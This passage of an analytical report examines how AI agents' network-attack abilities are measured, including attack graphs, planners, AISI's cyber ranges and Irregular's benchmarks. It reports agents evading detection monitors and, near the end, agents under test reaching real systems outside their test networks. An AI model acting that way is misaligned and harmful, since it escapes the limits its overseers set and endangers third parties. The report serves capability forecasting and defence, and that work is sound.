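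With the expert's plan, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps, Gemini 3 Pro completed three, and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed one. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result with a self-written plan, 19 of 20 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best fully autonomous result, 16 of 20. GPT-5.1 completed only 6 of 13 steps with its own plan and 2 of 10 when fully autonomous. Gemini 3 Pro did better with its own plan than with the expert's, completing five of nine steps. In a harder scenario with a ten-step expert plan, no model completed more than six steps.

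The comparison mostly favours expert plans but doesn't isolate the benefit of planning. An expert's list also shows which route works, so it gives the model knowledge as well as structure. The models' own lists had different steps, which makes the percentages hard to compare, and the published figures are the best of several runs. Only the fully autonomous version included the graph, and the model had the least other help in that version, so the graph's effect is unknown.

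One run shows another problem with scoring against a list. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the step in its own plan that required an administrator's credentials, but reached the protected file by a different route. It scored 19 out of 20 because it failed a step that turned out to be unnecessary.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a traditional planner. Its system, CheckMate, has a list of actions with preconditions and effects. When an action's effect is unknown in advance, as with a scan, the planner leaves it blank. A language model later reads the result and fills in the effect, and the planner works out which actions have become possible. This handles missing information without the probabilities that a POMDP needs. The language model still chooses among the possible actions and carries them out.

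CheckMate gained a working user session on 88 percent of 120 vulnerable applications. The researchers report success rates more than 20 percent better than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working alone. On 20 targets that both could break into, CheckMate cost 53 percent less and took 54 percent less time. In a test of consistency, CheckMate succeeded in all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code did so for 75 percent of tasks.

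CheckMate's ready-made actions could explain part of this advantage. To check, the researchers let Claude Code search a database of the same kinds of specialised tools and, separately, had it keep a structured plan in a file. Each change made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still cheaper, faster and more consistent. This is fairly good evidence that the planner saves effort, but weaker evidence about exploit chains, because each target was a single application with few chances to move between machines.

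Stevanovic and Wachter connected their automatically built attack graphs to an agent but did not measure its performance, and they state that their study does not establish that graphs improve an agent's success, efficiency, safety or reasoning. They propose comparing the same agent's results with no graph, with the raw scanner output, and with a finished graph. This would separate the value of the graph itself from the value of the information in it, which the Incalmo and *Autonomous Adversary* experiments could not do.

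### Actions that are not on the list

Given enough time, a classical planner will find a plan if one exists, but only among the actions it has been given. CheckMate's procedure reports a target as unsolvable when it runs out of actions to try, but as with an incomplete attack graph, this doesn't mean the target is safe.

A language model can write actions that nobody has listed. Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Code often wrote its own scripts when better specialised tools existed. They counted this as a weakness, and on their targets it did waste time. But the same habit would be an advantage against software for which no tool exists.

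Language models may also adapt better when an attack changes the network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that they can disregard outdated information, for example after a failed attack crashes a server, while a rule-based program needs explicit instructions to update its record of the network. But language models sometimes fail to do this. Drawing on the logs in *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun and colleagues describe agents that continued as if they had an administrator's credentials after every attempt to obtain them had failed. A planner with an accurate record would not have made that mistake, because the precondition for the next step would have been false.

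Lore captured 53 machines on that undefended network, so a forecast can treat 53 as a minimum for what automated attackers can achieve there. A particular AI agent might capture fewer, because it may choose badly even with all the same tools, or more, because it may invent a step that Lore lacks.

Lore will also perform about equally well next year unless someone adds actions or retrains its models. Better results would therefore come from its developers' work and would be weak evidence of how fast language models are improving. The two are harder to separate when language models write the planner's actions. *CVE2AP* (2026), for example, uses language models to generate attack paths in the standard language for planning problems, so the attacks available to a planner that uses these paths would depend partly on the model that wrote them.

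Holm and Helgeson expect fewer rule-based tools in future and are adding language models to Lore. They want Lore to handle tasks with no general solution, such as finding a flaw in a script that exists only on the target's own machines and so couldn't be covered in advance by a public list of exploits.

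## Capability tests that score progress along a planned route

To measure how far an AI agent can get in a network, researchers can build a network containing a working attack path, called the *planned route*, and count how many steps of that route the agent completes. Governments and AI companies now use such tests to judge new models. The score measures how far an agent gets along one route, but it doesn't measure how many routes the agent could find.

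### From an attack path to a score

Most tests of hacking skill use a simpler format, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is easy because a program only has to compare the submitted text with the right answer. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), most benchmarks record only whether the agent solved the whole task, and just four give partial credit. Without partial credit, an agent that completes every step except submitting the flag scores zero, the same as one that never found a way in.

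To give partial credit, designers write down the route and choose points along it that they can observe. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) does this for ten CTF challenges, each with a single solution path. The researchers took the milestones from human players' published solutions. Typical milestones are recovering a password, getting a first working session on the target, and gaining administrator rights. An agent can use any tool to reach them. A language model summarises the log of each attempt and judges which milestones the agent reached. The researchers checked these judgements against those of human raters. The score is the number of milestones completed.

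The best of the ten models tested completed 35 percent of the milestones on average. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so pass-or-fail grading would have given every agent a zero. The researchers left out the most expensive models to keep costs down, so the 35 percent does not measure what the best agents could do in 2026.

The meaning of a score depends on the choice of milestones. Wang and colleagues, who developed CheckMate, object to sub-tasks that reward an agent for an activity, such as running a scan, whether or not it gets the agent closer to the goal. They used a list of eleven milestones and judged by hand which ones an agent had reached. Finding several possible ways in and confirming which of them works are separate milestones on the list.

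CTF challenges also leave out much of what makes a network hard to attack. A typical challenge consists of a few Linux systems that can all connect to one another, with hardly any false trails. The solver doesn't have to explore, backtrack, or use something learned in one part of the network to get into another. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives these gaps as the reason the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, began to build cyber ranges instead.

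Some programs generate ranges automatically by combining attack steps from a library, which can produce many different routes. Ghanem objects that such ranges rarely have a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. AISI builds its ranges by hand to include such clues. This takes far more work, and by May 2026 AISI was still reporting results from only two ranges.

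### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The planned route has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network. Ghanem says attackers have many ways to get that access, and that AISI is more interested in what an agent can do afterwards.

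AISI uses the steps only for scoring. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tells the model when it has completed the whole task but gives no sign of partial progress. In the tests by Mamun and colleagues, by contrast, some models received an expert's list of steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole route, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the route in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

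Three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps behind Mythos Preview's April average. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview completed.

On a long route, small improvements at each step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes. Suppose an agent has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps and stops at its first failure.

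| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Attempts that reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 15 | 19 percent |
| 97 percent | 20 | 38 percent |
| 99 percent | 27 | 72 percent |

Between the first row and the last, the average number of steps completed less than doubles, while the share of finished attempts almost quadruples. The table doesn't describe any actual model, because real agents can retry a failed step and steps differ in difficulty. But it shows why a forecaster should look at both numbers. The average gives earlier warning because it rises before any attempt succeeds, and the completion rate is closer to what a victim would care about.

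Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. AISI's other range is better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it and the older one did not.

### Cooling Tower and early obstacles

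Cooling Tower has only seven steps and simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that an attacker must pass through first, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

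The April result shows a general problem with scoring progress along a route. On a 32-step route, an agent that can perform every step except the fifth scores 4, while an agent that can perform only the first ten scores 10, despite having far fewer skills. If a later model learns the fifth step, its score may jump to 32, and a chart of scores over time would show a sudden leap in ability even though the model had learned only one new step.

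The leap would still be real for the victim, because an attacker who can't get past the fifth step can't do the damage that comes at the thirty-second. A low score is therefore a reasonable measure of the current threat on that route, but a poor guide to how much work remains before the next model completes it. AISI found that even a model's release date is an unreliable guide, since the newer Mythos Preview was a later version of a model it had already tested.

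### Token budgets

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token budget limits how many it may use in one attempt and serves as a measure of computing effort. Hoffmann suggested describing simulated attackers by their budgets, and AISI similarly plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and it expected further gains with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later examined five models, including the newer version of Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, seemingly because it had reached the limit of its abilities early in the route. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off,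 probably because it was already completing most of the route.

To decide whether a model had levelled off, the researchers calculated

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *cap* is the largest budget tested, and y is the average share of steps the model has completed after using a given number of tokens. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, converts it into the gain expected from a tenfold increase. If g is below one percentage point, the model counts as having levelled off. On a 32-step range, that means a gain of less than about a tenth of a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Because this threshold is so low, a model classed as "still improving" may be improving very slowly.

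Large budgets matter most for comparisons between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from extra tokens, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, so that results are comparable over time. The curves for some older models on The Last Ones are also less certain at large budgets. For three of them, AISI's April averages cover 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that.

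The researchers also separated three ways in which models improve: solving tasks that earlier models could not, using fewer tokens on the tasks they solve, and solving those tasks more consistently. On 71 CTF challenges, newer models improved in all three ways, and the gains in new tasks solved and in consistency were larger on harder challenges. The researchers could not include The Last Ones in this analysis because it is a single task. A cyber range can show that a new model gets further, but a set of many tasks is better for identifying which kind of improvement is responsible.

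Token prices vary widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Whether the extra attempts would help depends on why they fail. If V4-Pro always stops at a step it cannot perform, more attempts will not get it any further. In AISI's test, V4-Pro made less progress than Sonnet 4.5.

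### Where an agent stops

Scoring progress along a planned route is more useful than a pass-or-fail score mainly because it shows where an agent stops. In AISI's July test, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. From this result, a forecaster knows which part of the route to watch when the next open-weight model comes out, and a defender knows which obstacle still stops GLM-5.2.

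AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The position of the stall doesn't show which is the cause, but other results from the same test hint at the second explanation. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, but on the ranges it only matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence, though, because it comes from few ranges.

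Reading the logs can narrow down why an agent failed. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) tests agents on 20 tasks involving systems with publicly known vulnerabilities and attributes each failure to the obstacle that caused it, even if the visible errors came later. For example, if an agent misjudged which part of a target was exposed and then tried one exploit after another without success, the study would record a failure to check the target properly.

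Tests can also measure the same kinds of skill alone and in combination. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds its scenarios from attack trees based on real incidents. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of test: a single task, one branch of the tree, and a whole campaign with several possible paths. Irregular reports that models commonly succeed at the separate tasks but fail on the branch that combines them. In those cases, the problem lies in joining the steps.

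### Choosing stages that AI could make cheaper

A count of completed steps is useful only if the steps resemble real attacks, so Google DeepMind studied attackers before writing any tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) compares this method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods. Its basket contains typical attacks, and the goal is to measure how much AI lowers the cost of each.

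They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports of major incidents and advice from experts. From these they chose attack types that are common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI. The paper refers to seven types but lists six:

- phishing, which tricks people with false messages
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable
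- interception of other people's communications
- SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites
- zero-day attacks

The next stage of the method is a bottleneck analysis, which looks for the phases of an attack where attackers struggle to make progress. The researchers divide each type of attack into the seven phases of the cyber kill chain and consider how much time, effort and knowledge each phase takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then judge how much AI could reduce these demands. Concentrating on bottlenecks makes sense because a model that removes the main obstacle could let many more people carry out the attack, while speeding up an easy phase changes little.

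The researchers and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges that test bottleneck skills. Some involve a single vulnerable program, some require the agent to avoid detection, and others take place on a simulated network. The researchers allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, 30 commands per attempt. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once, including 6 of the 8 easy ones and 4 of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones.

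| Bottleneck skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Staying undetected and covering tracks | 40 percent |
| Developing malware | 30 percent |
| Gathering information | 11 percent |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6 percent |

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at staying undetected partly because those tasks rarely need a long series of exactly correct commands. On other tasks, it often mistyped commands or invented command options, and it tended to use generic strategies. They concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack, but they tested only a model from early 2025 on a small budget. About a year later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

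The scores have become outdated faster than the method. Because the challenges are separate, an agent that can't exploit a vulnerability can still be tested on how well it avoids detection. On a route where the exploit came first, it would never reach that test. But most of the results don't show whether an agent can connect the stages. An agent that solved every single-stage challenge might still fail to use a password found on one machine to access the next. The simulated networks test some of this, and the framework could be combined with a range such as The Last Ones, which tests the connections but provides little information about the steps after the point where an agent gets stuck.

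The framework also depends on untested estimates of which attack phases AI will make easier. The researchers use these estimates to choose what to test, so they could miss an unexpected improvement in a phase they considered unimportant. They plan to keep updating the basket as attackers change their methods.

### Steps of unequal difficulty

AISI's average treats all 32 steps as equal, so six extra steps could mean six routine commands or six days of research. CTF benchmarks have the same problem. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that the time the first human solvers needed varies 747-fold across Cybench's 40 challenges. A model's overall success rate may therefore depend mostly on how many easy tasks the designers included.

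The number of steps depends partly on how the designer divides the route, as it does in any attack graph. Splitting one easy step into four raises the score of every model that can perform it. Two models' scores on the same range are still fairly comparable because the steps are divided the same way, but 22 steps on one range can't be safely compared with 22 on another.

Irregular has proposed giving every step its own difficulty score. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the designers of a scenario rate each step before testing any model. They rate up to five skills, such as gathering information and avoiding detection, usually from 0 to 10, according to how difficult the step would be for a person. The skill scores are then combined:

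step score = ln(Σ e^(cᵢ) − (n − 1))

Here cᵢ is the score for each skill and n is the number of skills. The exponentials give the hardest skill by far the most influence. A step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall, and a step with two skills at 3.0 gets 3.7. A skill that the step doesn't need scores 0 and adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so subtracting n − 1 removes the effect of unused skills.

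Irregular applied the method to a ten-step scenario based on the known methods of APT29, a group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, using stolen credentials to reach a second machine, scored 3.4, while the next step, collecting data there, scored 0.8. Under a simple count of steps, each would be worth one tenth of the total. The whole scenario scored 5.4, which includes an allowance for the difficulty of coordinating a long operation. Irregular recommends reporting the individual scores alongside the total because two scenarios with the same total can be difficult for different reasons.

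The ratings are still expert judgements, although Irregular uses written guidelines and has colleagues review the ratings. They also measure difficulty for humans. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore pass a step rated 3.4 and get stuck on one rated 0.8. The ratings would then help explain the result, by showing that the model got stuck because of a weakness specific to it.

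### Routes that earn no credit

A network usually contains attack paths besides the one its builders planned. An agent that takes one of these may get a lower score for reaching the same goal, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the experiment by Mamun and colleagues.

Designers can reduce the problem by closing off alternative routes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with one solution path to make the order of the milestones clear. Rodriguez and colleagues limited each exploitation challenge to a single program, machine or protocol, partly to keep the agent from solving it another way, such as by stealing a password. This limit gives the cleaner measure of exploitation they wanted, but it also excludes shortcuts such as the saved password in the three-machine network, even though real attackers have no reason to prefer a software flaw to a password.

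Ghanem criticises ranges for human training on similar grounds. These ranges often limit what the player can do because they exist to demonstrate one vulnerability, whereas attacking a company network is an open-ended search in which some chains of steps may lead nowhere. Irregular's campaign-level tests allow several paths and measure how well a model chooses between them and recovers from mistakes, but Irregular acknowledges that these tests are much more complex to design.

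For forecasting exploit chains, the most serious limitation of a planned route is that the score does not show whether an agent could have reached the goal another way. Suppose two agents both complete all 32 steps, but one could also have reached the goal in 50 other ways and the other knew no alternative. They would get the same score, but blocking one step would stop only the second agent. To tell them apart, researchers would have to block the planned route and rerun the test, or use a network with no planned route, such as the Zero Energy range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

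### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A high score on these ranges is evidence only about weakly defended networks, because an agent that sets off alarms while completing 32 steps might not get past the fifth if defenders were watching.

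The designers knew this from the start. In early 2025, Ghanem said that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first he would check, and that AISI built its ranges from full virtual machines partly to allow realistic monitoring. AISI has since said that undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models.

The Google DeepMind challenges suggest how much detection can matter, at least for an older model. In one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to search a large file system without alerting a program that monitored running processes. It succeeded in 50 percent of attempts when it could see how the detection worked and in 5 percent when it could not. In a similar task that involved encrypting the files, the success rates were 44 and 10 percent. Completing a step unnoticed is therefore a separate ability from completing it, and a range without monitoring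 does not measure it.

Automated defences are easier to add than human ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy has protective software on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests probably now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model's score could fall from one test to the next because it faced a better team.

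## Capability tests with no planned route, and findings on live networks

A test with a planned route measures only how far an agent gets along a path the researchers already know. To find out whether the agent can find its own paths, they can secure a network as well as they know how, or give the agent real software, and see whether it gets in. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand whether there is a way in.

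### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. SpecterOps is best known for BloodHound, a program that draws attack graphs of Windows networks, so people who knew attack paths well helped build the range, but they planted no route through it.

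The fictional company keeps its office, management and research accounts in separate systems, and its administrators have to use a dedicated workstation. To solve the range, an agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. Zorz reports that the agents received only this objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
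| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Most headlines cite 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, but those figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took about a third of the model's median time. Twelve successes in a row are impressive but don't prove that the model would always succeed, because an agent with an 80 percent success rate would still have about a 7 percent chance of solving all 12.

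GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to interpret than a failure on a planned route. A failed attempt on The Last Ones still produces a count of completed steps, but Zero Energy has no list of steps, so its main result is pass or fail. If every model had failed, the reason might have been that the network had no way in. The two Astra models found one, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about the model, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

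Several conditions made the task easier. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range is small and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in than at a real company but also less to search.

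AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. Treating them as a minimum is right in a forecast, but only for networks that nobody is monitoring.

### An unplanned connection

A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. They still had no login credentials, but AISI treats the results as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network. The 23 successes are strong evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

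AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with expert review, but the finished network still contained a connection that its designers didn't know about. An attack graph, or any other map based on their plans, would have lacked it too. A graph based on the network's actual settings might have included it, but only if someone had written a rule for that kind of error.

AISI also found that both Astra models carried out what it calls "original and experimental security research", which is a greater problem for anyone drawing the graph in advance. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. No attack-graph program could have had a rule for a technique the models invented.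 Its graph might still have contained part of the route, because a new technique may replace only one step of a familiar path.

### How many routes the models found

AISI writes that the models identified "attack paths" it had not placed there, but the headline results count solved runs rather than routes. Neither the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) nor Thesis9's detailed account gives the number of distinct routes. If each run ended at its first success, the 23 solved runs could have used anywhere from one to 23 distinct routes.

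Even a full count of the routes an agent used would probably understate how many it could use. Suppose a network has 50 possible routes and an agent picks one at random in each of 12 successful runs. It would use about 11 different routes on average, leaving about 39 unseen. A real agent is unlikely to choose at random. If it took the same route 90 percent of the time, there would be a 28 percent chance that all 12 runs used that route, and the agent would appear capable of only one. As with a planned route, researchers would have to block that route and rerun the test to find out what else the agent could do.

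### Real products with no planted flaws

Zero Energy is a single network, and each model solved it either every time or never, so the results show little about partial ability. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark covers more targets. It gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or planned path, and an objective that testers can verify, such as running code on the target. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a zero-day or exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration.

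In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and the results don't follow them closely. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, doing better on them than on the medium ones, yet it failed more than a third of the easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Some of this could be chance if a level contains few challenges, but GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can solve many hard challenges without having mastered the easier levels.

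The unsolved challenges are also ambiguous. When a test has a planned route, its designers know that the goal is reachable, so any failure is due to the agent. A real product may have no flaw that achieves the objective, or none that anyone could find on a reasonable budget. The 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve probably include some that are solvable and some that aren't, and nobody can tell which a given challenge is until a later model or a person solves it. The score of zero on the elite challenges could mean that the models are far short of the required skill, that they are just short of it, or that some of the targets are secure.

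GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database system, and Irregular reproduced it in several versions, including the latest at the time. FrontierCyber counts such a discovery as one solved challenge, but it would add a step to the attack graph of every network where an attacker can reach a vulnerable copy of that database. In some of those networks, it would complete a path that had been missing a single step.

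Another discovery counted as a solved challenge, but the score overstates its value to an attacker. The model found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. With the usual settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox, so in a real network this exploit would be only the first step of a chain.

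### Single skills and whole operations

All the discoveries Irregular describes concern individual products. Its CyScenarioBench benchmark, which consists of long operations with many stages, comes closer to testing exploit chains. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the benchmark was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

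Irregular also gave both models short tasks that each test one skill. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks, and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These gains look modest beside the doubling on CyScenarioBench, partly because a score of 94 percent has little room to rise. Small improvements at each step may also have added up, as on a long planned route, but the results don't show how much of the doubling came from this and how much from better planning or recovery from mistakes. Scores on short tasks can level off while the ability to complete whole operations is still rising quickly, so a forecaster who relies on those scores could underestimate progress.

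Evasion barely changed, from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run of Zero Energy, but there was no security team to evade.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while in AISI's test the same model repeatedly took over a network that experts had designed to be secure. Both findings may be right despite the apparent conflict, because the two tests used different definitions of security. An attacker facing a single well-protected product can exploit only that product's flaws, but an attacker on a network can also exploit any mistakes in the connections, permissions and settings that join its products, even if each product is sound. Irregular carried out its assessment with OpenAI, the model's developer, so similar tests by groups independent of OpenAI would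 be useful.

### AISI's own cloud platform

Networks built for testing lack the old decisions, exceptions and half-finished changes that build up in a system people use for work. AISI therefore also used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud-based research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on the platform's staging copy, where engineers try out changes. The copy held no real data, but it had the same defences as the working platform, and the weaknesses applied to both.

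The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or credentials. One model found a chain of five independent steps that gave an ordinary user access to other users' work without those users doing anything. This cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers described the path as "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the underlying misconfiguration.

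The engineers found the chain comprehensible once they had seen it, meaning they could follow how each step made the next possible. Attack graphs record this information, so one could have represented the path. The difficulty was knowing that the steps existed. Public vulnerability data would not have helped much, because the chain relied on how AISI had set up its own platform. If the graph's data had lacked any one of the five steps, the graph would have missed the whole chain.

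The £150 covers only the tokens for that discovery. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, but AISI's staff also had to build the automated test, supervise some of the work and check the findings. How they divided this work affected what they found:

- A model that only read the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were less serious than it suggested or impossible to exploit. Checking them took so much of the senior engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method, although it was the easiest to start.
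- An agent that attacked the staging copy on its own found the misconfiguration behind the five-step chain. So did a security researcher who worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

A forecast that counted the flaws in the first kind of report would overstate what an attacker could do. The automatically built graphs for web puzzles had a similar problem, because they included many doubtful paths. An agent that has to carry out its attack gives better evidence, because a step that doesn't work stops it.

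The exercise also provides some evidence about detection, which Zero Energy could not. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't report that anyone tried to stop the agent, so the exercise shows that a defender with the more advanced system would have been warned, but not whether the warning would have come in time to stop the agent.

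### Agents and professionals on a university network

The AISI study had no human attackers for comparison. A team led by Stanford researchers had already compared human testers with AI agents on a university's working network of about 8,000 machines, in an experiment that Jones reported in 2025. The experiment included ten professional penetration testers, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs several others and a separate component checks their findings.

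ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The score reflected how difficult each finding was and how much harm it could cause. ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals. Some of these agents used the same underlying models as ARTEMIS, so the supporting software must account for part of the difference. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

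The differences between the lists of findings are more useful for forecasting exploit chains than the ranking. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, so it could get into an old server whose web page the professionals' browsers refused to load. But it had trouble with graphical screens and missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found. An attack graph based only on the agent's findings, or only on the professionals', would have lacked a step that the other found.

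The experiment scored vulnerabilities separately, so it doesn't show how many complete paths anyone found. It was also easier than a real attack, because the university's security staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have stopped. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, well before the ones that solved Zero Energy, so ARTEMIS's second place reflects the abilities of an older generation of agents.

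### Where the graph ends

Anyone drawing an attack graph has to decide which machines, accounts and people to include. During 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test networks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports cases involving models from four companies, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 such runs out of 122 in a test that permitted internet access. Even an accurate graph of the test network would have contained none of those systems.

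A more thorough scan may find flaws on the company's own machines that the graph is missing, but no scan of the company's network will reveal a route that runs through someone else's network.

Suppose an outside contractor maintains the database server in the three-machine network and has full control of it through a remote connection. In the earlier example, repairing the last flaw on that server closed every path to the goal. An attacker can now reach the goal by breaking into the contractor's computer and using its connection, without touching the web server, the office computer or the repaired flaw. A graph that covers only the company's three machines would still show no path to the goal.

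The company could add the contractor to the graph, but the contractor has suppliers too, and the company has no right to scan their networks. It could instead represent everything outside as a single node and assume that an attacker there can obtain any outside account or connection. The graph would then include the contractor's route, but almost anything with an outside connection would appear reachable, which is too pessimistic to distinguish a well-run network from a careless one. In practice, a finding that no path exists applies only to attackers who stay within the graph's boundary, and any report of the finding should state that boundary.

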